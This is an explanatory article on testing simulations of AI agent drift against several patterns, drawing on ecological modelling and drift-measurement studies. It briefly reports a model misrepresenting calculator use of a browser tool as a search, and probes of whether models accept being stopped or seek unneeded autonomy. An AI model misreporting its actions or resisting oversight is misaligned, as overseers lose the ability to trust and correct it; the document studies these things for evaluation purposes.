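# Pattern-oriented validation of AI drift simulations

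## Simulated drift and why one matching curve is not enough

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools and memory to work over many repeated steps, often for the same person or on the same project for months. Its behaviour can change over that time even if nobody retrains the model, because the agent keeps reading a growing record of its own past work. Drift is a lasting change in an agent's behavioural tendencies, relative to its own earlier behaviour or to a matched control. The target deployment is the long-running real use that a researcher wants to understand, such as a coding assistant working on one codebase from January to October. A drift simulation is a shortened laboratory run, or a computer model, meant to reproduce that deployment's drift.

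Pattern-oriented validation tests a simulation of AI drift by checking whether the simulated and real drift curves begin to rise at the same point, move in the same direction, grow at the same rate, level off at the same height and fall back equally far after a correction. The usual check measures only how far the simulated curve lies from the real one. The name comes from pattern-oriented modelling, the practice in ecology of testing a simulation against several observed patterns at once.

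### Why researchers shorten months of use

*Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) describes an extreme case of current practice, in which agents assist with continuous work on one codebase for months, across many uncounted sessions. These agents keep a plan but lose the reasons for it, and they propose work that already exists. There are few operational records of such deployments, and most of the evidence on ageing agents comes from benchmarks.

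By the time a six-month test ends, the system under test may no longer exist. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) point out in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that evidence about an AI system expires when its model, document collection or tools change. Testing the agent on its first day is no substitute for a long test. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) argue in *Your Agents Are Aging Too* that an agent with frozen weights still changes as it compresses its history, retrieves from a fuller memory and revises old facts. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that alignment drift, a gradual departure from intended behaviour, unfolds over hundreds or thousands of interactions and shows no anomaly at any single step.

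So developers run compressed simulations and use the results to decide whether to release an agent, how often to clear its memory and which countermeasure to build. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) ranks three countermeasures by how much drift each removes in simulation, from 52 percent for periodic summaries of the agent's history to 70 percent for reminders built from its early behaviour. A team that picks the top-ranked one is relying on the simulated drift having roughly the same shape as real drift. If real drift happens in the first hour and then levels off, a summary every fifty turns comes too late to prevent it.

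### Three kinds of simulation

An accelerated live run puts a real agent through real steps but skips the idle time between them. Zhu and colleagues did this with ten memory systems and six models, on timelines of 50 to 200 generated sessions. After each session, the memory system rewrites its store using the old store and the new dialogue. At checkpoints, the agent answers test questions from memory, and its accuracy over time forms an ageing curve. When the experimenters swap the underlying model mid-run, they use a paired run without the swap as the control. The curves measure only whether the agent still gets facts right, not whether its habits or values change.

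Drift simulations resemble use-rate acceleration, a reliability engineering technique in which testers run a system more often than a customer would, so that wear shows sooner. Pan and colleagues list it among the techniques that carry over from hardware to AI. It assumes that use causes ageing, which is only partly true for agents, since users change their habits and operators install updates by the calendar. Researchers must also choose a speed-up factor, the amount of laboratory activity that stands for one unit of deployment time. If the target agent has one session per working day, 200 sessions stand for forty weeks. If it has ten, they stand for four weeks, and the same run puts the same change in behaviour in a different month. The speed-up is also physically limited. On *EMIP* (2026), a platform for experiments with agents and people in the game Minecraft, researchers can speed up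 the game world, but the language models still need computing time and the human participants still need time to respond.

In a replay, the researcher feeds the transcript of a real deployment to a model and looks at what the model does next. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, collected 57 long working sessions, mostly software projects, from volunteers. At several points in a session, they copied its state, asked the copy unrelated questions and then discarded it, so that the questions could not affect the session itself. As a control, they gave the same model filler text of the same length and turn structure. They define drift as a change in the observable manner of the answers compared with a matched context, and they do not claim that an inner self has shifted. Replay provides realistic material quickly, but the people in the transcript cannot react to the model now reading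 it.

The remaining kind has no running agent in it, or only a stylised one. *Drift No More?* (2025) offers a compact mathematical example. Let $D_t$ be the divergence between a model and a reference at turn $t$. Then

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t,$$

where $g_t$ is the systematic pull that comes from imperfect memory, $\eta_t$ is bounded random noise and $\delta_t$ is the effect of corrections such as reminders. Everything depends on $g_t$. Suppose that at each turn it adds a tenth of the distance still remaining to 0.40. Divergence then climbs quickly, slows and settles near 0.40. If $g_t$ were a positive constant, divergence would grow without end.

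Rath's simulation models 847 workflows of up to 1,847 interactions, representing 3 to 18 months of business use, and scores the agents against correct answers set by its own parameters. Such models need few resources and can run to any horizon, but the modeller's choices determine the shape of the drift. The survey of agent security makes a similar point about a diffusion model by Lam and colleagues, in which behaviour diverges markedly after about 1,000 interactions. It treats that figure as an order of magnitude because real inputs may vary much more or much less than the simulated ones.

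### The five signatures

The comparison covers five features of drift, called signatures. Onset is the point at which drift first exceeds what measurement noise explains. Direction is which behaviours change and which way each moves. Rate is how fast drift grows after onset. Saturation is whether drift levels off, and at what level. Reversibility is how much drift disappears after a stated intervention, such as a reminder or a cleared memory, and whether it returns.

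Published accounts of drift differ on these features. In Rath's simulation, drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions and then speeds up. The stability index falls by 0.08 per fifty interactions at the start and by 0.19 between interactions 300 and 400. Ding and colleagues instead found a shift that is often present at the earliest position they measured and persists without steady growth. In *Drift No More?* the divergence hovers around a bounded level. Part of the disagreement must come from the measures used, since a composite index of simulated workflows and the tone of a model's answers are different quantities. Even so, a developer deciding when to intervene needs to know which of these shapes the target deployment has, and an average distance between curves is a poor way to find out.

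### What one average error misses

Pointwise agreement is the closeness of two curves at each moment. Researchers usually sum it up as a root-mean-square error: take the gap between the curves every week, square it, average the squares and take the square root. For a real curve $D$ and a simulated curve $S$ over $n$ weeks,

$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(S_t - D_t)^2}.$$

Zero means that the curves coincide. Squaring makes one large gap count for more than several small ones.

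Now take an invented deployment of forty weeks. Drift is the share of test questions on which the agent behaves differently from its control, and it rises from 0 to 0.40 along an S-shaped logistic curve:

$$D(t) = \frac{0.40}{1 + e^{-(t-14)/2}}.$$

The curve's midpoint falls in week 14 and its scale is 2 weeks, so most of the rise happens between weeks 8 and 20. A laboratory run produces the identical curve fourteen weeks late, with its midpoint in week 28. Its direction, rate and final level are still right.

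Its error comes from the stretch between the two rises, where the curves lie 0.40 apart. The gap lasts fourteen weeks, but it opens and closes gradually, which removes about two weeks' worth of squared error at each end and leaves the equivalent of ten full weeks. Ten weeks at $0.40^2 = 0.16$ total 1.6. Dividing by forty gives a mean squared error of 0.04, and the square root gives a root-mean-square error of 0.20.

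A "simulation" could also be a horizontal line at 0.26, the average of the real curve over the forty weeks. It is 0.26 too high at the beginning and 0.14 too low at the end, and its error is 0.17. By this measure, the flat line in this example, which shows no drift, matches the deployment better than an otherwise accurate copy that runs more than about eleven weeks late.

| Simulated curve | RMSE over 40 weeks | Onset | Saturation |
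|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy, 14 weeks late | 0.20 | 14 weeks late | correct, at 0.40 |
| Flat line at 0.26 | 0.17 | none | no rise to level off |
| Straight line, up 0.013 a week | 0.07 | immediate | never |
| Flat line at 0 | 0.31 | none | no rise to level off |

Weather forecasters have long called the cause the double penalty. A forecast that puts a storm in the wrong place incurs one error where the storm was and another where the forecast put it. Skok and Pic (2026) explain in *A dataset of one-dimensional idealized probabilistic fields* that a forecast of no event therefore scores better than a forecast of the event slightly out of place. Their test cases for scoring methods include logistic steps shifted by up to fifty grid points, which present the same problem as the drift example. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*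 (2024) applies the same definition of the double penalty to shifts in time.

With drift, the double counting of a timing error is clearest in the weekly growth. The deployment's drift grows around week 14 and the simulation's around week 28, so the simulation is wrong in both periods. The root-mean-square error of the weekly growth is about 0.025 for this late copy, compared with 0.018 for a simulation with no growth at all. In the level of drift, the two errors merge into one long gap because drift, unlike a storm, persists. This is why a flat line at zero does badly in the table and a flat line at the average does well.

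The effect matters most when someone tunes a simulation to bring its error down. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, give the algebra for a simple case. Let the true quantity have a standard deviation of 1, and let the prediction have a standard deviation $\sigma$ and a correlation $\rho$ with the truth. The expected squared error is

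$$\sigma^2 + 1 - 2\sigma\rho,$$

and it is smallest at $\sigma = \rho$. With a correlation of 0.6, a prediction that swings as widely as reality has an expected squared error of 0.80, and one with its swings cut to 60 percent has 0.64. Tuning therefore flattens the curve. This has happened on a large scale: GraphCast, a weather model that its developers trained on squared error, resolved features only down to about 1,250 kilometres, and Subich and colleagues brought that to 160 kilometres by changing the error measure. A drift simulation tuned the same way would tend to lose its onset first, since a sudden rise at an uncertain date is just the kind of feature that squared error smooths away.

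The opposite failure is a curve with the wrong shape but a low error. The straight line in the table starts at zero and climbs by 0.013 every week. Its error of 0.07 is about a third of the late copy's, but it has no quiet period before the rise and never levels off. By week 40 it stands at 0.52, where the real drift has been steady at 0.40 for months. If extended, it would pass 1.0 in week 77, which is impossible for a share of test questions. A developer who trusted it would conclude that the agent gets a little worse every week and needs regular resets, even though the deployment in the example drifted during one period and then stopped changing.

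The signatures distinguish these cases. The late copy matches on direction, rate and saturation but misses the onset by a stated number of weeks, so the researcher can investigate the delay. A wrong speed-up factor is a possible cause but an unlikely one here, because it would have stretched the rise as well as delaying it. Nobody intervened, so neither the individual curves nor any average over them can show whether the drift is reversible.

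### Where the average error is the right test

Pointwise error is still the right measure when the simulation is a calibrated forecast, when it follows the same timeline as the deployment and when somebody will act on its value at a particular date. In week 20, the late copy is at 0.01 and the real agent is at 0.38. An operator who had delayed a memory reset because of the simulated value could rightly call the simulation wrong, however well its curve matched the real one in shape.

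OpenAI's work on simulated deployment is the clearest AI example. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations from an earlier model, removed the last reply and had the candidate model write a new one. They counted how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared, recorded those rates as fixed forecasts for GPT-5.4, and ran the same count on real traffic after release. The gap between predicted and observed rates is the right measure for such a forecast. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error across its GPT-5-series forecasts was a factor of 1.5. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", where the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and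 the observed rate was 35.2.

Williams and colleagues also compared their forecasts with a flat line, the assumption that every rate stays as it was under the previous model. Across all 20 categories, the simulation's average score was no better than the flat line's, because many rates hardly moved. The simulation came closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by at least half. They separately checked whether the forecast had the right direction and whether the list of misbehaviours had missed an important one, so they did not rely on a single number even for a task well suited to pointwise error. Their method covers one reply at a time and has no time axis, so it can forecast how often a new model will misbehave, but not when an agent begins to drift or whether the drift stops.

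### The same move in hydrology and system dynamics

Hydrologists, who predict how rainfall becomes river flow, came to distrust the single average for similar reasons. Gupta, Wagener and Liu (2008), in *Reconciling theory with observations*, object that reducing a long record to one error figure discards most of its information and mixes the rest, so the figure no longer corresponds to any particular behaviour of the river. Estimating ten unknown quantities in a model takes about ten independent pieces of information, and the average error supplies one. A good match can also be easy to get, because the same rain drives both simulated and observed flow and makes them rise together. The match therefore reveals little about whether the model correctly represents how the ground turns rain into river flow.

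They single out the Nash efficiency, a popular score in their field, because it compares a model with a very weak baseline, a flat line at the observed average. A score of 1 is perfect, and anything below 0 is worse than the flat line. In the drift example, the endless straight line scores 0.81 and the late copy scores −0.41.

Gupta and colleagues recommend extracting signatures from the record, each chosen because theory connects it to some part of the model. In hydrology, these include the height of a flood peak, its timing and the distribution of high and low flows. A mismatch in a signature then suggests which part of the model is wrong. If a tracer poured into the real system comes out in two pulses and the model produces only one, the model probably lacks a process. They note that much of this restates what modellers did by eye before computers made it easy to minimise an error. They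 also concede that in flood forecasting, accuracy matters more than whether the model has the correct structure, which is the same exception described in the previous section, but in another field.

System dynamics, which models feedback in firms, populations and economies, reached the same position through its work on long-term policy. Barlas (1994), in *Model validation in System Dynamics*, emphasises predicting patterns, such as trends, periods, amplitudes and time lags, over predicting points. He sets out six steps for behaviour that settles into a steady rhythm. The modeller first compares and removes the trend, then compares the periods, the averages, the variations and the time lag, and computes a single summary figure for the discrepancy only after the model has passed all of these.

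Drift belongs to Barlas's other branch, which covers one-off changes such as S-shaped growth that the record cuts short. For these, he considers standard statistical tools practically useless and recommends comparing visible features of the curve, such as the height of a peak or the number of inflection points. This comparison relies heavily on visual judgement. Barlas and Kanar (2000), in *Structure-oriented Behavior Tests in Model Validation*, later automated part of it with a classifier that checks whether a model's output belongs to the class the modeller expected, such as exponential growth, S-shaped growth or oscillation. Barlas also holds that a model can be valid only for a stated purpose, and that matching behaviour counts for little until there is independent reason to trust the model's structure. Both conditions apply unchanged to AI.

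Researchers have measured drift in real sessions and simulated it in generated ones, but as of December 2026 no published study appears to have compared a simulation of AI drift with a real deployment on all five signatures. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025), a review of social simulation with language models, names pattern-oriented modelling as the established answer to the problem that different rules can produce the same overall outcome. The review also explains that this answer is harder to apply to language-model agents because nobody can read an agent's rules from its weights.

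The closest related work is *SLALOM* (Lee and Seering, 2026), a workshop paper on simulated human groups. It criticises what it calls point-matching, the comparison of final totals, because a simulation can reach the right end state by an implausible route. Its method sets gates, which require each measured variable to lie within a given range at a given stage of the process. Lee and Seering built the gates from recordings of 15 four-person design teams, measuring how far one speaker dominates, how varied the ideas are and how closely members match each other's language. To score a whole trajectory, they use dynamic time warping, which stretches and squeezes the time axis to align two curves as closely as possible. In the drift example, this would overcorrect for differences in timing. The late copy would align almost perfectly, the score would not reflect its fourteen-week delay, and only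 the gates' time windows could catch it. Lee and Seering tried the method on three hypothetical trajectories. The one with the expected phases had the smallest distance, 0.049, compared with 0.096 for one that stagnated and 0.480 for one that ended in runaway dominance.

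## How ecologists test a simulation against several patterns

Ecologists often have to predict what a population will do over decades from a few years of patchy records. Their simulations contain unmeasured quantities, such as the chance that a young lynx leaves the forest on a given day, and many values for them fit the yearly counts equally well. Pattern-oriented modelling narrows them down by keeping only the versions of the model that reproduce several separate features of the real system.

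Grimm, Revilla and colleagues (2005) presented testing against several patterns as a general strategy for agent-based models in *Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems*. These models simulate every animal, tree or household individually, and the behaviour of the whole system emerges from what the individuals do. The agents in this literature are simulated organisms or people, not language models.

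### What counts as a pattern

A pattern is any regularity in observations that carries information about the process behind it. It can be a number, a trend, a map or a sequence of events, and one record may contain several patterns. *From theory to practice in pattern-oriented modelling* (Gallagher, Chudzinska and colleagues, 2021) identifies three in a single series of animal counts: the range within which the counts stay, the rate at which the population grows, and short-term swings that follow the seasons or the weather. A modeller can test a simulation against each separately.

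A strong pattern clearly indicates the process that produced it and is usually quantitative. Weak patterns are often qualitative, and many different models can reproduce them. The range of the counts is a weak pattern because it rules out only models that are badly wrong. But Gallagher and colleagues argue that several weak patterns together can be at least as informative as one strong pattern.

A common illustration is the search for a stranger in a crowd of 600, when the searcher knows that she is a woman in her thirties with red hair. About 300 of the people are women. If one in six of those women is in her thirties, 50 remain, and if one in 25 of those has red hair, two remain. No single fact would narrow the search this far, but the three together do because they are unrelated. If the stranger were a man over eighty, also knowing that he had grey hair would rule out hardly anyone.

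### Deciding what the model must contain

Patterns shape a model's design, because a model can be tested only on things it represents. Grimm and colleagues give the example of old beech forests, which form a mosaic of patches at different stages of growth and have layers of foliage at different heights. A model that only counts trees can produce neither pattern, so the modellers had to give the forest a spatial layout to produce the mosaic and represent height to produce the layers. Gallagher and colleagues advise leaving out even a well-documented pattern if it is irrelevant to the model's purpose, since each added pattern requires the model to simulate more processes.

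The aim is structural realism, which means that the model produces the patterns through the same processes as the real system. Gallagher and colleagues illustrate this with crowded plants. As a stand of plants grows, some die for lack of light and the survivors get bigger, so average weight rises along a characteristic line as density falls. If a modeller wrote that line into the program as a rule, the output would match the field data, but the match would not show that the model works like the real system. In a structurally realistic model, each plant has a position and competes with its neighbours for light, and the modeller checks whether the line appears.

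Simple mathematical models of drift can easily reproduce a pattern only because the modeller built it in. If the modeller chooses the pull in the equation from *Drift No More?* so that divergence levels off, seeing it level off in the output doesn't test the model.

### Comparing theories of behaviour

Patterns can also help modellers decide between theories of how individuals behave. They put one theory at a time into the model, keep the rest fixed and check which versions reproduce the patterns.

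Huth and Wissel (1994), in *The Simulation of Fish Schools in Comparison with Experimental-Data*, simulated leaderless schools in three dimensions, with each fish steering by its neighbours. It was unclear how a fish responds to several neighbours at once; it might follow only one, or average their influence. According to Grimm and colleagues, this work compared eleven theories of that response. All eleven produced schools with similar distances between neighbouring fish, so measuring distance alone would have given no reason to prefer any of them. They differed in polarisation, the degree to which the fish all point the same way. Schools were realistically aligned when each fish averaged over several neighbours, but too disorderly when it followed only one.

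Polarisation was informative because it depends on how many neighbours influence each fish, which was the point in dispute. In a separate simulation, *Order and flexibility in the motion of fish schools* (2002) also links higher order to more neighbours influencing each fish. But according to IGB's *Traffic rules of shoaling fish* (2011), a press release from a Berlin research institute, scientists who filmed mosquitofish with slow-motion cameras concluded that each fish needs to watch only its nearest neighbour. Mosquitofish may differ from other species. The method also can only rank theories that somebody has written down, so a different single-neighbour rule might have passed too.

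Railsback and Harvey (2002), in *Analysis of Habitat-Selection Rules Using an Individual-Based Model*, worked with mostly qualitative patterns. They modelled a 184-metre stretch of a Californian stream as a set of cells with different depths, currents and food supplies. Every day, each simulated trout moves to the best cell within reach, and the competing theories differ in what makes a cell the best. A trout might maximise its growth that day or its chance of surviving that day. Or it might maximise its "expected maturity", which is

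$$\mathrm{EM} = S_{\text{risk}} \times S_{\text{food}} \times F.$$

All three factors cover the next 90 days. $S_{\text{risk}}$ is the probability that the fish escapes predators and other dangers, $S_{\text{food}}$ is the probability that it doesn't starve, and $F$ is the fraction of breeding size that it will have reached by the end of that period.

Railsback and Harvey selected six ways that real trout and their relatives had responded to changing conditions in earlier studies, and they stated beforehand what would count as reproducing each one.

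| Response of real fish | Growth rule | Survival rule | Expected maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest fish holds the best feeding spot, and the next largest takes it over | yes | no | yes |
| Fish move to the edge of the stream in a flood and return afterwards | yes | yes | yes |
| Young trout use faster water when a larger species competes with them | yes | no | yes |
| Young trout use shallower and faster water when predatory fish are present | no | yes | yes, mainly in depth |
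| Adults use faster water in warmer seasons | no | no | yes |
| Adults accept more danger when food runs short | no | no | yes |

Only the expected maturity rule reproduced all six patterns, so Railsback and Harvey rejected the other two rules. The flood response did not exclude either of them, because the fast mid-stream current during a flood is bad for both growth and survival. The response to season would have been enough on its own to exclude both, and so would the response to scarce food.

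The test with scarce food shows why. When the experimenters cut the supply by two thirds, fish that maximised growth stayed where they were because the same cell still had the most food. Fish that maximised survival did not move either. Under the expected-maturity rule, the four largest trout left a cell with a daily survival probability of about 0.998 for one with 0.996 and more food. Over 90 days, that lowers their chance of escaping predators and accidents from roughly 84 percent to 70 percent, but they move because they would probably starve if they stayed.

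The predator test is less convincing than it looks in the table. The young trout were expected to move to water that was both shallower and faster. Under the expected-maturity rule, their average depth fell from 35 to 27 centimetres, but the average current hardly changed, from 20.5 to 21 centimetres per second. The survival rule, which performed worse overall, produced a clear shift in both. Railsback and Harvey explain that most of the shallow water in the original experiment was also fast, while their simulated stream had slow shallows too. This explanation is plausible, but they could offer it only after seeing the result. Under a stricter criterion, the expected-maturity rule would have had five matches out of six.

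A model can also pass at one level and fail at another. The same group tested its trout model on whole populations in Railsback, Harvey and colleagues (2002), *Population-level analysis and validation of an individual-based cutthroat trout model*. The model reproduced several field patterns, but not how much the number of fish in each age class varies. The group suggests that the sites may differ, that real predation may be more erratic than the model assumes, or that the field workers may have misjudged the ages of the fish. The mismatch alone cannot show whether the model or the data is wrong.

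### Filtering parameter values

In a third use, the modeller keeps the model's rules fixed and searches for acceptable parameter values. The modeller generates many sets of values, runs the model with each set and keeps only the sets that reproduce every pattern.

Wiegand, Revilla and Knauer (2004), in *Dealing with uncertainty in spatially explicit population models*, did this for brown bears after a reintroduction programme in Austria. Field data left most of the model's parameters very uncertain. Of 557 parameter sets, only 10 reproduced all five patterns in the known history of the population. Keeping only those 10 sets reduced the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of most predictions from about 0.8 to about 0.2. For an average forecast of 50 bears, that would be a standard deviation of 10 bears instead of 40.

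Bear sightings from only part of the study area barely reduced the uncertainty of the predictions, because they carried little information about the population as a whole. Different patterns that did reflect the whole population led to the same predictions. The number of patterns is therefore a poor guide to the strength of a test. A drift study with ten measures of an agent's tone and none of its actions would have the same weakness as the local bear sightings.

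Kramer-Schadt, Revilla and colleagues (2007), in *Patterns for parameters in simulation models*, filtered movement rules and parameter values together. They wanted to know how young lynx in Germany move through the landscape when they leave home, but their radio-tracking data gave only one position a day. They wrote four rules: a random walk, a random walk that tends to keep its direction, a walk that prefers suitable habitat, and a walk that does both. For each rule, they tried 70 to 8,400 parameter sets and compared the results with four patterns in the tracking data. The table gives the percentage of parameter sets that matched.

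| Movement rule | Habitat use | Dispersal distance | Staying in the known area | Daily distances | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 59 | 3 | 26 | 0 |
| Random, keeps direction | 0 | 60 | 4 | 25 | 0 |
| Prefers habitat | 76 | 45 | 58 | 26 | 11 |
| Prefers habitat, keeps direction | 86 | 56 | 46 | 37 | 18 |

Kramer-Schadt and colleagues would have ranked purely random walks first if they had looked only at how far the lynx travelled. They ruled these walks out because no setting reproduced the animals' use of habitat.

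Many parameter sets still survived, 1,535 for the last rule and 90 for the simpler habitat rule. Kramer-Schadt and colleagues describe the typical outcome as a cloud of acceptable values, and they regard its size as uncertainty that the existing data cannot reduce. The four patterns also overlap, so together they exclude fewer parameter sets than four unrelated patterns would. If they had been unrelated, only 8 percent of the last rule's parameter sets would have passed all four (0.86 × 0.56 × 0.46 × 0.37), but 18 percent did, because a set that matches one pattern is more likely to match the others.

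### Fitting criteria and over-fitting in the vole model

The bear and lynx modellers planned for the patterns from the start. Topping, Dalkvist and Grimm (2012), in *Post-Hoc Pattern-Oriented Testing and Tuning of an Existing Large Model*, applied the method to a finished field vole model that researchers had used for about a decade. The model simulates individual voles in a detailed landscape where farmers plant, mow and harvest. The team adjusted 17 of its parameters.

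The team chose patterns that did not duplicate one another. Once the model had to match the density of females and the ratio of the sexes, for instance, the density of males would have added nothing. Four sets remained, each with a written criterion:

- the age and sex structure of a Finnish population, with a tolerance of 2 percent for the sex ratios and for female density
- densities in 22 combinations of habitat and season, with an average error below 0.5 on a natural logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 1.65
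- how far voles move, from a trapping study in Sweden, mostly within the ranges that the field workers had reported
- the ability to produce three types of population fluctuation, including a stable five-year cycle

The team measured the simulated voles the same way field workers had measured real ones. It placed virtual traps in the same grid as the Swedish study and recorded only the animals that came within a metre of a trap. Ecologists call this the virtual ecologist approach. It makes the comparison fair because a simulation can record the position of every animal every day, and that complete record can differ from a trapper's sample even when the populations are identical.

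The fitting took about 48,000 runs, each lasting between half an hour and twelve hours. The team soon obtained an excellent match to the Finnish age structure by simulating a uniform block of good habitat, but the same parameter values produced completely wrong densities in the Danish landscape. The team traced the conflict mainly to the death rate of moving voles, which the artificial block had distorted. It then rebuilt the Finnish study site, an island, from satellite images and tourist descriptions, and started again. The final version is a compromise. Its error for the male age structure is 0.298, although the team could reach 0.088 by fitting that set alone. The team also accepted a 2.1 percent error in one sex ratio, just outside the stated tolerance.

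Despite this success, Topping and colleagues warn that the published field studies left out much of what had shaped their results, such as the layout of the land or the state of the vegetation. A modeller who guesses the missing details and then tunes the model to match the results closely may be fitting it to the guesses. They suspect that their own map of the island is wrong in its details. They call this kind of fitting a passive form of over-fitting, which narrows the range of conditions in which the model can be trusted. To limit this, they required less precision with each further set of patterns. A drift simulation tuned to an old deployment log could be over-fitted in the same way if the log omitted a change of model or a cleared memory.

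They also argue that patterns should not be completely independent. If each pattern depended on its own parameter, the modeller could adjust the parameters one by one until the fit was perfect, and that fit would not be evidence for the model. The sex ratio and age structure of a vole population both result from the same births, deaths and movements, so a change that improves the match to one can worsen the match to the other. Related patterns need not be duplicates. Male density duplicates female density and the sex ratio because it can be calculated from them, whereas age structure is linked to them only through the biology, which the model has to represent correctly.

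Even a good match leaves parts of a model untested. Topping and colleagues found that changing how often male voles in their model try to kill unrelated young had no effect on the fit to any pattern. They kept the behaviour anyway, because field biologists know that it occurs and because it could matter in sparse populations.

### Secondary predictions

A model tuned this much can match its patterns without being right. Modellers therefore look for secondary predictions, which are results the model produces but that nobody used to build or tune it.

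The beech forest model is the standard example. Its makers designed it around the mosaic of patches and the layers of foliage. Because it represented individual large trees and their positions, it also produced the ages of canopy trees and the locations of the oldest trees. Grimm and colleagues report that these agreed with observations from old-growth forests. Nobody had adjusted the model to match those observations, so the agreement is better evidence for its structure than another match to the mosaic would be.

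Grimm and colleagues also discuss a model of the Anasazi, farmers who lived in Long House Valley in Arizona until about 1300. Simulated households decide each year where to live and where to grow maize, based on harvests reconstructed from climate records. Archaeologists have evidence of both the valley's population over the centuries and the location of its settlements, so the model can be tested against where people lived as well as how many there were. The model reproduced the broad history of the valley, but some simulated households remained after the real inhabitants had left. Poor harvests alone therefore do not seem to explain why everybody left, which gives archaeologists a reason to look for a social cause.

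Ecologists also use weaker versions of this test. Gallagher and colleagues describe an elephant model whose developers set 11 unknown parameters from one population and then checked the same patterns in other family groups. This guards against fitting the quirks of one data set, but it doesn't test whether the model reproduces any new kind of pattern. Topping and colleagues checked the fitted parameters. They had let the voles' territory sizes and minimum breeding ages vary freely, and most of the fitted values fell within the range published in field studies.

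A researcher could tune a drift simulation until the onset and rate of drift match those in the deployment, and then test whether it correctly predicts how far the agent recovers after a memory reset. The test would count only if the researcher had not used the recovery data for tuning.

### Subjective choices and slow adoption

Pattern-oriented modelling has no rule for choosing the patterns. Gallagher and colleagues acknowledge that modellers tend to use patterns they are familiar with, taken from data that earlier researchers collected with familiar methods and for other purposes. Each pattern has its own biases. They advise choosing patterns to suit the model's purpose and taking them from several levels, such as the behaviour of single animals and the size of the population, so that the biases are less likely to coincide. This helps, but two careful teams could still choose different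 patterns for the same model and disagree about whether it passes.

Modellers also have to judge how many patterns to use and how wide to make the criteria. If they use too few patterns, many different models pass. For example, the textbook model of wolves and sheep reproduces the cycles of predator and prey while ignoring age, body condition and social structure, all of which affect real populations. If the criteria are too narrow, a good model fails because it does not reproduce the noise in the data. Gallagher and colleagues prefer accepting anything within a stated range to searching for the single best fit, because a range allows for errors in the observations. They leave open how a modeller should weigh failure on one pattern against success on another, and list several options, from strict pass-or-fail filters to combined rankings.

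Using the five drift signatures removes some of this freedom because the list is fixed before anyone sees a curve. Researchers still have to choose which behaviours to measure and how wide to make each acceptance band.

Few modellers use the method by name. Gallagher and colleagues searched the Scopus database in June 2020 and found that the number of publications mentioning pattern-oriented modelling had not risen meaningfully in a decade, while publications on agent-based models had multiplied. They suspect that newcomers have trouble recognising patterns in their own systems and do not know when to apply them. The count probably understates actual use, because many experienced modellers work this way without using the term, as Topping and colleagues point out. Software can handle the routine parts. *Simple example*, by Global Ecology Lab, demonstrates the poems package, which builds many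 versions of a population model, runs them and selects the group that best matches a set of target patterns that the user has to supply.

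## Measuring drift and its direction

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a measurement of drift has to separate this ordinary variation from lasting change. Otherwise, the onset, rate and level of a curve of drift over time are not meaningful.

### Probes, controls and the null test

The researcher first writes a set of test questions, called probes, and asks the same ones at every checkpoint. If the questions changed, they could be the reason the answers changed. The researcher also needs a matched control, a copy of the model that undergoes everything except the suspected cause of drift. For a coding agent with months of accumulated history, the control could be the same model with that history replaced by filler text of the same length, as in the replays by Ding and colleagues.

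Both copies answer every probe more than once, which lets the researcher run a null test by comparing two sets of answers from one unchanged model. The measured drift should be zero apart from chance. If an unchanged model regularly shows six points of "drift", a six-point result in the deployment is not evidence of real drift.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, ran these checks on two small models that anyone can download. Qwen3.5-9B can reason step by step before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct cannot. The probes cover three behaviours:

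- self-interest: whether the model turns down resources, access or autonomy that its task does not need (30 questions, each in six wordings)
- oversight: whether it accepts that its operator may stop or modify it (30 questions, each in six wordings)
- harmful requests: whether it refuses them (35 questions from a public benchmark)

Another language model labels each answer as aligned or not. Drift is the difference, in percentage points, between the share of aligned answers from the changed model and the share from its control.

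Kaplan ran the null test on 40 versions of the models. The two sets of answers on self-interest typically differed by about 3 points, but in both directions, so the average difference was only 0.6 points. The test wrongly indicated a real difference in two of the 40 cases, as expected with a 5 percent error rate. An operator who tests an agent weekly for 40 weeks should also expect about two false alarms.

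Readings of the unchanged Qwen also varied by up to 3 points between server instances. A null test for a long deployment should therefore compare readings of an unchanged model from different dates and machines, since two batches from the same afternoon would not capture this variation.

To create drift of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on 6,000 medical questions. The share of subtly harmful answers in the training data, called the dose, ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The control was the version trained only on correct answers. Even that training lowered the share of harmful requests the models refused, by 19 percentage points for Llama and 31 for Qwen with its reasoning switched off. Using the untouched models as the control would have included these drops in the measured effect of the harmful answers.

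### The smallest drift that the probes can detect

Kaplan defines the minimum detectable drift as the smallest change that the test would find 80 percent of the time. With SE as the standard error of the measured change,

$$\text{minimum detectable drift} = (1.96 + 0.84) \times \text{SE} = 2.8 \times \text{SE}.$$

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5 percent, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection at 80 percent. The table lists the limits, in percentage points, for three comparisons in which Kaplan found little or no drift.

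| Comparison | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on, 75% dose against control | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off, 25% dose against control | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama, control against untouched model | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so lowering Llama's limit on self-interest from 10.8 to 5 points would take about 140 questions instead of 30. More wordings of the same 30 questions would help less, because a model tends to answer different wordings of a question alike. A better grader would hardly help, since the grader caused only 2 to 16 percent of the variability and most of the rest came from the models' own randomness.

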